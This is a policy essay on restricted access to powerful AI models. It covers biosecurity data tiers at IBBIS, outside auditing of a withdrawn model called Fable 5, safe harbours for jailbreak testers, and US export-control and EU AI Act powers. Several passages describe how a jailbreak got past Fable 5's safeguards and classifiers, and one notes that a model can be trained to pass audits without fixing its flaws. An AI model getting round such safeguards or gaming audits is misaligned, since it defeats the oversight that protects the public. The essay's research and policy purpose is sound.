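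Restricted models can also improve the open tools. Mythos 5.1 rewrote parts of seven open-source biology models, including Evo 2, so that they ran up to 2.5 times faster with identical results. Anthropic estimated that this would cut computing costs by 30–60% on some analyses and planned to publish the improvements. Anyone who uses those tools, including academic laboratories, would benefit without needing access to Mythos.

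### How IBBIS shares sensitive research

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a 2025 paper in *Science*, provides a working example of restricted access outside the AI companies. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested something dangerous. Wittmann and colleagues tested whether that software would recognise proteins of concern after AI tools had redesigned them. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

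The screening programs missed many of the redesigned versions. Before publishing, the Microsoft-led team told the software's developers and worked with them on repairs. Afterwards, the programs caught an average of about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work like the originals. Security researchers disclose software flaws in a similar way, but this repair was incomplete, and full publication could have helped someone look for versions the programs still missed.

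Scientific journals normally expect authors to share data and code so that others can check their results. *Science* agreed to a compromise in which the paper is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent nonprofit based in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the paper's authors, described the arrangement in *When AI Meets Biology* (2025). Researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and an expert biosecurity committee reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms.

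IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard, so a researcher who needs only a summary does not have to qualify for access to the software. Under the arrangement, material can be released once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely.

Under this arrangement, unlike in the AI companies' programmes, the authors do not decide who may check their work. A Microsoft competitor or critic can apply to IBBIS instead of Microsoft. The endowment also means that IBBIS does not need to please Microsoft each year to keep the service running. But approved researchers receive the material itself, so IBBIS can enforce an agreement against someone who passes it on but cannot revoke access to copies. OpenAI had the same problem with its GPT-2 partners.

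### Proposals for managing tools and data

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, has proposed managed access for biological AI tools. Developers would assess what their tools could do, restrict the riskier ones to legitimate users, and leave the rest open. Administration is likely to be the difficult part, because checking applicants and hosting a model securely would take money and staff for years after the research grant has ended. A shared body like the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) could do this for many laboratories.

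*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), also in *Science*, proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for handling pathogens. Most biological data would remain open, and the strictest controls would apply to a small amount of new data that could teach a model what makes a pathogen dangerous. Biologists already accept similar controls on human genomes and medical records, which many repositories share only with approved researchers.

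Controlling new data is more promising than recalling old data, which people have already copied. It could also limit what open models can do, since retraining a model to restore a missing ability requires suitable data. The controls would burden researchers who study outbreaks and need to share results quickly, so the review would have to be fast.

Any system of restricted access needs a way to tell which tools and models have become risky. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reports that AI models' scores on biological tests have risen clearly across generations. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors, but only because their developers have added safeguards that make them refuse risky tasks. SecureBio wants the US government to help build the capacity to track models' biological abilities.

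## Can outside researchers still study a model after it is withdrawn?

Once a developer withdraws a hosted model, outsiders can study it only if the developer keeps it running for them. During the Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026, US government testers could examine Anthropic's repairs, but independent researchers had no public version to test. Developers had previously kept retired models available for research, but they had retired those models because newer ones replaced them, not because of danger.

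### Why researchers want a model back

Suppose a university researcher had wanted to check in mid-June whether Amazon's jailbreak report justified the shutdown. With Amazon's prompts and the flawed code, she could have tested Anthropic's claim that other models found the same vulnerabilities, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still online. She could not have tested what Fable 5 did with those prompts, or what it would do with slightly different ones, which was the question that most worried officials.

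An outside researcher might want to reproduce research done with the model before it was withdrawn. A newer model is a poor substitute. If she gets a different result, she can't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the change of model caused the difference, as AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* points out.

Researchers need the old version to test a repair fully. They can use the repaired system to confirm that an attack now fails, but they need both versions to measure what else changed, such as whether the new safeguards block more harmless requests. They also need the old version to learn why the original safeguards failed.

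Amazon's technique got past the safeguards around Fable 5, so anyone repeating the test would need the classifiers as they stood in June as well as the model's weights.

### What each depth of access can establish

| Access | What the researcher can do | What she could learn about Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Send prompts and read the answers | Whether Amazon's technique worked on the public system |
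| A version without safeguards | Send the same prompts with refusals and classifiers off | What an attacker could do after getting past every safeguard |
| Internal signals | See activations, the probabilities of possible next words and the classifiers' responses | Whether the classifiers nearly caught the technique or missed it completely |
| Full access to the weights | Retrain the model and trace how its parts affect an answer | Whether it has abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal |

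Querying a model can reveal a failure more easily than it can rule one out. Suppose the researcher tries a jailbreak 300 times and it never works. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing that result (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). So she can rule out a success rate much above 1%, but not one slightly below it. At a 1% success rate, an attacker would need about 100 attempts on average, which is not many for an automated attack. Her result also applies only to the technique she tried.

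*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case against relying on queries. Auditors cannot test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors who see only the final output cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, which would be a serious limitation with Fable 5.

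Access to a model's internals allows stronger attacks. An auditor can calculate how a small change to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of finding such changes by trial and error. The auditor can also retrain the model, which can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

Studying a model's internals can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor could collect transcripts in which the model treats conservative and liberal users alike, but another prompt might still reveal a difference. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

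"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues for giving auditors "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results. For a withdrawn model, this could include records of what the developer knew before launch.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires, at minimum, the ability to query the system, because queries show how it would behave in practice. This is compatible with Casper's argument, since the minimum may not be enough.

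Outside researchers can have deep access to a model without receiving its weights. Besides remote analysis of the kind Shevlane proposed, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model or work at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. These methods suit a model that is too dangerous for public use, although a remote interface that reveals too much could help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

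### What has changed since 2024

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside auditors of the leading closed models had publicly reported having little access beyond querying the models and reading limited documentation. By January 2026, some evaluators could also read models' reasoning and had more time, according to Charnock and colleagues. But access was inconsistent, and evaluators often had days rather than weeks.

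In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which depend partly on how much an auditor has to take on trust. They put the best current practice at the first level. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company at the highest level, but they don't think the top two levels are technically or organisationally feasible yet. They also note that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. This influence is a particular problem after a withdrawal, when the developer wants its product back on sale.

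### Two retired models that researchers kept

Research access to a model can end abruptly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page dates the shutdown of its Codex models, which wrote computer code, to 23 March 2023, three days after the announcement. AI Snake Oil found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. Some may have discussed Codex without using it, but the search also missed papers published outside the sources it covered.

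In an email to customers, reproduced in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI cited the progress of its newer GPT-3.5 models at coding as the reason for withdrawing Codex. It was not responding to a safety problem. After complaints, Sam Altman wrote that "we will continue to support it for researchers", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023).

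Researchers had to apply through a form, and OpenAI decided who qualified. AI Snake Oil criticised the process as opaque and noted that OpenAI offered access only for "a limited period of time", without saying how long. OpenAI later listed the main Codex model, code-davinci-002, for another shutdown on 4 January 2024. Research access probably ended then, although OpenAI does not explain the second date. If so, researchers got about nine extra months, which is enough to finish a project but not for someone to check it years later.

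OpenAI now gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and it may sell dedicated capacity to customers who need the model for longer. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 was due to stay online until October 2026. But OpenAI can shorten the notice if it has safety or compliance concerns. Researchers could therefore get the least warning about dangerous models, where there may be the most to investigate.

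In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that Anthropic uses significantly in-house, which matters for a model such as Mythos Preview that never went on general release. Anthropic listed the loss of research on past models among the drawbacks of retiring models.

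These were also ordinary retirements. Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with their number. Keeping the weights is inexpensive and lets Anthropic bring a model back, but it does not give researchers a right to use the model. The promise does not mention classifiers, so Anthropic could fulfill it and still be unable to recreate the system that Amazon tested.

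Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic promised to grant those requests liberally but did not commit to doing the same for other models. Opus 3 is an easy case, because the public had been using it since March 2024 and it was far weaker than the newest models. If a developer withdrew a model because it was too dangerous for paying users, it would have to vet researchers who wanted access, and probably supervise their work.

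### Who tested Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic says its own teams carried out some of the thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so it is unclear how much of that work outsiders did.

The shutdown reduced the number of people who could test the model. Under the export order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give the UK's AI Security Institute access, because the institute's staff were abroad and many were presumably foreign nationals. The order was meant to protect national security, but it could have excluded some of the people who knew the safeguards best.

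The tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, were the closest the 2026 events came to outside research on a withdrawn model. They were useful for deciding whether to reopen the service but added much less to public knowledge. Anthropic reported CAISI's favourable verdict but not its methods or results, so other researchers have little to check.

When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic opened a wider channel through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. Security researchers can use it to submit possible cyber jailbreaks for review. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock.

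The scheme lets people outside the small group of official testers contribute, and Amazon's report had shown how valuable such people can be. But participants can use only the public model and have to guess why a classifier blocked a request. The scheme also requires the model to be online, so it could not have helped anyone investigate the shutdown while it lasted.

### The EU's undefined "appropriate" access

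The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a common standard for evaluators. Developers can voluntarily follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter expects developers of the most advanced models to have independent outside evaluators assess those models. Developers are exempt if a model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

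The Code gives examples of what evaluators might need. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists activations, gradients (which show how a change inside the model would affect its output), records of the model's reasoning, and versions of the model with the fewest safety measures. The examples cover most of what Casper and colleagues asked for, but the Code does not specify which evaluators should get which access, or when. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, so a company that only lets evaluators query the model and one that gives them full internal access could both claim to comply.

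The Code is more definite about time and treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had one week, a quarter of that time, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

Charnock and colleagues propose matching the level of access to the stakes of the evaluation. Queries and basic information could be enough for a minor update. They would reserve the deepest access for cases such as a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. A withdrawn model whose return depends on testing would fit that description.

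It is less clear that the Code would help after a permanent withdrawal. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to carry out a full risk assessment at least before putting a model on the market. That rule would give a developer with no plans to sell the model again little reason to let evaluators back in. RUSI also reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator, although the Office has legal powers to request access.

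### Testers without an invitation

A researcher who looks for jailbreaks without permission may break the developer's terms of service. The most likely consequence is a ban, which would end her project and could cut off her other work. If OpenAI has flagged her as potentially high risk, GPT-6 Astra may also refuse her requests more often than an ordinary customer's, which could skew her results without her knowing.

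The company could also sue her for breach of contract. In the United States, she might face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. It is unclear how far that law covers someone who sends unusual prompts through her own account, especially since the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But that policy does not bind private companies, and because it was written for research on security flaws, it may not cover a study of whether a model gives biased or dangerous advice.

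Supporters of a safe harbour want developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith. Brundage and colleagues recommend a targeted version that would protect only auditors who follow established best practices, without leaving a gap in liability. A tester who published a working attack on a hospital would presumably still be responsible for the damage.

It is harder to protect researchers from bans than from lawsuits. A company can read a researcher's explanation before deciding whether to sue, but its automated systems may have to act before they can distinguish her from an attacker. Registering testers in advance would help, but it would also let the company turn away its critics. An independent body could register them instead, much as IBBIS decides, without asking Microsoft, who may see sensitive biosecurity data.

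Outside researchers' protection from bans and lawsuits still depends in large part on each developer's policies. Businesses that invite reports of security flaws often promise not to sue people who follow the programme's rules, but each business sets its own rules. When Anthropic announced the HackerOne scheme, it invited jailbreak reports but did not mention any protection from bans or lawsuits. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the steps that developers and policymakers needed to take.

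Even a generous safe harbour would mainly help people testing models that are still online. It could have protected an independent researcher who found Amazon's jailbreak on 10 June. By 13 June, she would have needed Anthropic to switch the model back on for her. If she was not American, she would also have needed the government's permission while the export order was in force.

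## What legal powers can withdraw a model or let research on it continue?

The US government used an export-control power aimed at foreign military intelligence to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Lawyers disagree about whether that power covers a model people use over the internet. The European Union has a power designed for withdrawing AI models, but it only took effect in August 2026. Neither power gives researchers a right to keep using a restricted model. A British scheme does more to protect research, but only for one kind of test.

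### The letter to Anthropic

Lutnick's letter of 12 June was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, usually publishes rules on which exports need a licence. An "is informed" letter lets BIS privately tell a single company that it needs one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, a scope Just Security calls unprecedented.

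Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used that power before, according to an export control expert cited in a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The second is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will benefit military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

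This second provision did not fit the case well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's text defines a "military-intelligence end use" as, roughly, using an item to develop, operate or repair military equipment in support of a military intelligence agency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain which such use Fable 5 made possible. The rule also names only a few countries, while his letter applied equally to civilians in unlisted countries such as Norway.

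Commerce could answer that the rule also covers diversion, where an item reaches a forbidden user indirectly. That worry is reasonable for Fable 5, since a Russian intelligence officer could have signed up from almost anywhere. It is less convincing for Mythos 5 because Anthropic had vetted the users, although officials distrusted some of Anthropic's choices.

In the letter, BIS invited Anthropic to apply for licences, but it reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. The controls would last until BIS sent another letter. Negotiating was therefore Anthropic's best way to get them lifted, and both letters that restored access followed talks with officials.

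The restriction could also affect companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a deemed export could occur if a company's foreign staff used the model indirectly. For example, an American firm's coding assistant might pass a Canadian employee's request to Fable 5 without anyone noticing.

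### Is using a hosted model an export?

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export can mean sending an item out of the United States, or releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only answers to her prompts, not the model or its source code, and the weights stay on a server.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this exchange is probably not a release. In 2016, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release unless the technology is revealed. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

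Commerce would probably reply that enough answers can amount to a copy of the model. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of prompts and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The Harvard essay responds that if object code is not a controlled release merely because source code could be reconstructed from it, model access should not be one merely because the model could be distilled. This argument is good for ordinary users and weaker for a laboratory that is running a distillation campaign, but Commerce did not limit its order to such laboratories.

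*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that the model's answers might be exports even if access to the model is not. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items could include equipment and software for cyberattacks. A working exploit might meet that definition, and the customer clearly receives it. This theory fits the danger better than treating access as the export, because it concerns the information that leaves the server.

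However, it would justify controlling dangerous answers, not stopping a foreign user from asking for something harmless, such as a cooking recipe. To defend a complete ban, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. It would then need to win the factual dispute over Amazon's jailbreak as well as the legal argument.

In January 2026 the US House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cover foreign remote access to controlled US technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that export law has not traditionally covered such access. The bill does not prove this, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

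Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest case of controlled technology. A control on the weights alone would mainly affect foreign employees who work with the weights, possibly including researchers needed to repair the safeguards, and would not affect ordinary customers of a hosted model. Open-weight models have largely escaped these controls. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that nobody can practically contain such a model's global distribution after publication.

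The Treasury could instead use its sanctions powers, which it already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the law behind those powers bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The Harvard essay calls the export-control route novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein considers it legally plausible but shares some of that uncertainty, doubting that remote use is an export.

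### Notice, appeal and the courts

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, and companies can challenge the result in court. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from both the comment process and court challenges under the Act, in a section printed in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds what Congress authorised, but it loses the usual grounds for challenging a poorly reasoned decision.

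The Export Control Reform Act (text on FindLaw) requires a comment period when the government identifies emerging technologies for control. It also lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls by informing a particular person. Commerce could read this as permission to impose controls before seeking comment, but a critic could reply that interim controls apply only to technologies the government has already identified.

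On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had followed the notice process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They also asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk, the results of any tests on competing models, and the criteria for restoring access. They requested a reply by 26 June. Lutnick restored access for the first organisations that same day.

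BIS has an internal appeal process, set out in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*. Anyone directly and adversely affected by one of its administrative actions can generally appeal to the under secretary within 45 days and is owed a written decision with reasons. The process offers little help in an emergency, though:

- The order stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it.
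- The under secretary can refuse a hearing.
- The only deadline for a decision is "a reasonable time", and the decision is final.

In an appeal, Anthropic would also have been asking an under secretary to overturn a letter signed by his boss. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, before the 45-day window for an appeal closed.

Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation technology, sued the US on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted a judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left the court with much less to decide. If such a case went ahead, the government could show the judge classified evidence without letting the other side see it.

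Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the export restrictions to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks that the models "now" presented, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Commerce kept the power to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm found no criteria in the letter for reimposing controls, and no promise of notice or a hearing.

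### The research exclusion in export law

The export rules contain a research exclusion, but it would not have kept Fable 5 available. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts technology and software that result from such research and are intended for publication. Under a note to the rule, the exemption does not cover controlled technology or software released to researchers for use in the research.

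If a university team had finished testing Fable 5 before the shutdown, the exclusion would help it publish its findings without a licence, but would not entitle a French colleague to repeat the tests. Section 744.22 does not help the colleague either, because its only licence exception covers certain exports for government purposes.

The Commerce Department can let research continue by naming approved organisations, as it did for Mythos 5 on 26 June after Lutnick determined, according to Axios, that appropriate safeguards were in place. Researchers whose employers are not on the list do not benefit.

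### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It concerns "covered frontier models", meaning models whose advanced cyber capabilities pass a threshold. Under the order, agencies must develop a classified process for measuring those capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

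The secrecy prevents developers from tuning a model to score just under a threshold, and attackers from learning which skills worry the government most. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat competing developers alike. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the agencies. It also sets no threshold for biological capabilities, so a model could be very dangerous in biology without becoming a covered model.

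Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. They can also work with the government to select those partners, who get early access to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

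In the text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though news reports, including the Winnipeg Free Press's, often described them as a wait before public release. Trump set no limit on how long the partners may have a model before everyone else, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days for a model that goes through every stage.

The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or approval of new AI models, but the disclaimer applies only to the section that creates the voluntary framework. Another section preserves the powers that agencies already have. Lutnick's letter resembled a mandatory licensing requirement, but it relied on export law, which did not depend on the order, so the two do not formally conflict. Spencer Fane nevertheless argues that letters backed by criminal penalties make the voluntary framework coercive in practice, because a developer that declines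 to take part knows what else the government can do.

The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a university that wanted to be a trusted partner could not sue under it if officials left it out. Trump did tell the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is the closest the order comes to promising anyone access, but it concerns defence rather than research.

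Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The clearest signs that it is in use come from the companies. Anthropic promised on 30 June to give agencies early access to its models, and Spencer Fane reports that the company also agreed to join the government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the order called for. When Google held back Gemini 4 Argon in September, it said it was taking part in the government's voluntary pre-release testing. It is harder to tell how agencies apply the threshold or choose partners.

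### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

On 26 June, before the framework was finished, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. The Winnipeg Free Press reports that OpenAI did this at President Trump's request, and that Sam Altman had discussed the release with Lutnick two days earlier.

OpenAI did not believe that Sol crossed its risk threshold. It considered the model better at helping people find and repair vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks. But it acknowledged that Sol might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. OpenAI may therefore have wanted a gradual launch even without the government's involvement, which mainly affected who got the model first.

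The Sol arrangement was a request that no public licence requirement supported. It was gentler than the letter to Anthropic but harder to challenge, because a security company missing from the list had no order to appeal against and no published criteria to meet. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it is hard to know how freely it agreed, since it was negotiating with the department that had shut down its competitor's models two weeks earlier.

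Altman's objection to the government picking customers applies equally to the executive order, which would make joint selection of customers a normal part of releasing covered models. The order sets no end date for this selection phase, so it could continue indefinitely.

OpenAI did not have to restrict every later model to a short list of government-approved customers. It released the more capable GPT-6 Astra, for example, to paying ChatGPT users. Government approval was therefore a stage in one launch and had not become a permanent condition for selling stronger models.

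### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. A developer that sells such a model in the EU must document it. If the model poses a systemic risk, meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline.

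Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It must give reasons for requiring access.

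Where "necessary and appropriate", Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act requires an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but it does not repeat that condition in the line about restricting or withdrawing a model. The Commission would still have to show that a withdrawal was necessary and proportionate, so in practice it would probably want an evaluation first.

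A developer also has procedural rights under Article 94. The Commission must give its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a response, though it can shorten this in an emergency. The developer can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue. The Commission can also make a developer's promises to reduce a systemic risk legally binding.

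If the Commission had received Amazon's report on Fable 5, it could have asked Anthropic for its test results, run its own attacks on the safeguards and then requested a repair or a withdrawal. This process would have given Anthropic a much better chance to argue that the flaws were minor, but it would have taken far longer than an afternoon. That delay is a disadvantage if a jailbreak is as serious as US officials feared.

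The comparison is hypothetical because the Commission did not yet have these powers when the letter was sent to Anthropic. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could only enforce them from 2 August 2026, about seven weeks after the letter. Articles 91 to 93 and the related fines are now in force. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

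### The EU's research exclusions

Article 2 excludes two kinds of research from the EU AI Act. The first exclusion covers AI models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. The second covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

A university that builds a protein-design model and uses it only for research could rely on the first exclusion, even if the model can design something dangerous. A company training its next general model could rely on the second until it launches the model. Other laws still apply to both, including rules on pathogens and personal data.

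Neither exclusion clearly protects research on a commercial model after its withdrawal. Anthropic did not develop Fable 5 solely for science, and it had already put the model on the market. Using the model only for experiments does not change why Anthropic built it. Even where they apply, the exclusions exempt research from the Act's duties but do not require any developer to provide a model.

The Commission could still let research continue, because Article 93 allows it to request a restriction instead of a full withdrawal. It could ask a developer to end general access but keep the model available to approved laboratories. It could also have its appointed experts continue to evaluate the model. However, the article does not require the Commission to consider researchers, so their access would depend on whether it did.

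### Testing for illegal images in the UK

Some research on AI models is difficult because the output is illegal. In the UK it is a crime to create an indecent image of a child, including a realistic AI-generated one. A developer that tests whether its image model can produce such material could therefore commit an offence. It can instead study the training data or test related prompts, but these are indirect ways to check whether the safeguards work.

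In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test directly whether models can produce child sexual abuse imagery. The government also planned to have experts design safeguards for the testing, including measures to secure the material and protect the testers' welfare.

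Under the scheme, a researcher is protected only once the bill and further regulations are in force and she has authorisation. An announcement or a vote in Parliament is not enough to make a test lawful.

Unlike the US and EU powers, the British scheme removes a legal obstacle to needed research. It does not withdraw a model, and authorising a tester would not oblige the developer to give them access. This matters less for open-weight image models, which a child-protection organisation can download and run without the developer's help. To test a hosted model, the organisation would need the developer's cooperation, because the ordinary service would block its prompts or close its account.

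### How the routes compare

| | US export letter | US executive order | EU AI Act | UK testing scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published criteria** | A broad risk test; none for restoring access | Classified threshold; none for choosing partners | Duties and systemic risks defined in law | Left largely to regulations |
| **Reasons given** | Military-intelligence risk, without details | No duty to explain a designation | Commission must state its grounds | Depends on the regulations |
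| **Appeal** | To the under secretary; limited court review | No new enforceable rights | Right to respond; EU courts | Depends on the regulations |
| **Time limits** | None; lasts until another letter | 30 days for government access; none for the partner stage | Deadlines for information; none for a withdrawal | Depends on the regulations |
| **Provision for research** | Covers published results, not access to a controlled model | Trusted partners, with no place reserved for researchers | Research-only models and work before launch | Authorised tests for illegal imagery |

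The export letter is the fastest of these routes and gives the affected company the least protection. The EU's procedure is much fairer to developers, who have a right to be heard, but that right does not help researchers who lose access when a developer agrees to withdraw its model. Neither system gives researchers a clear right to take part in the discussion.

A government could keep its full power to withdraw a model and still specify in the order which kinds of research may continue, who can approve them, and when the order and its exceptions will be reviewed. Commerce's exemptions of 26 June did part of this, but they came two weeks after the shutdown, and laboratories not on the list had no published way to ask to be added.

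## Does restricted access help defenders, and does it keep others out?

Restricted access helped defenders find thousands of serious software flaws in 2026, but repairs were much slower. By November, open-source maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Keeping others out was also difficult. Unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and seven months later anyone could download a model that roughly matched Mythos 5 in British hacking tests.

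### What the first partners found

By 22 May, about six weeks into Project Glasswing, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. That is an average of about 200 each. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

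Anthropic did not explain how the partners counted the flaws. They may have used different severity scales, and the total does not separate flaws that a person had confirmed from flaws that only the model had rated. Anthropic withheld the details because many of the flaws still had no patch. That is a good reason, but without the details nobody outside the project can check the total.

The Firefox figure is smaller but more useful because it counts vulnerabilities that have been fixed. Mozilla fixed 271 in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Of the early results, this is the closest to a before-and-after test, but Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time or used better tools. The security writer Bruce Schneier points out that attackers can never use those 271 flaws again, though this applies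 only to users who have installed the update.

### From a candidate to a patch

Partners mostly repair their own software in private, so outsiders can't trace what happened to the 10,000 flaws, but they can follow a separate effort in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software. A Claude model flags a possible flaw, then one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges its severity and writes a report. Anthropic sends the report privately to the software's maintainers, who write and release a patch that users then have to install. Some reports skip the outside check, sometimes because maintainers have asked for the raw findings.

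Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates flagged by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
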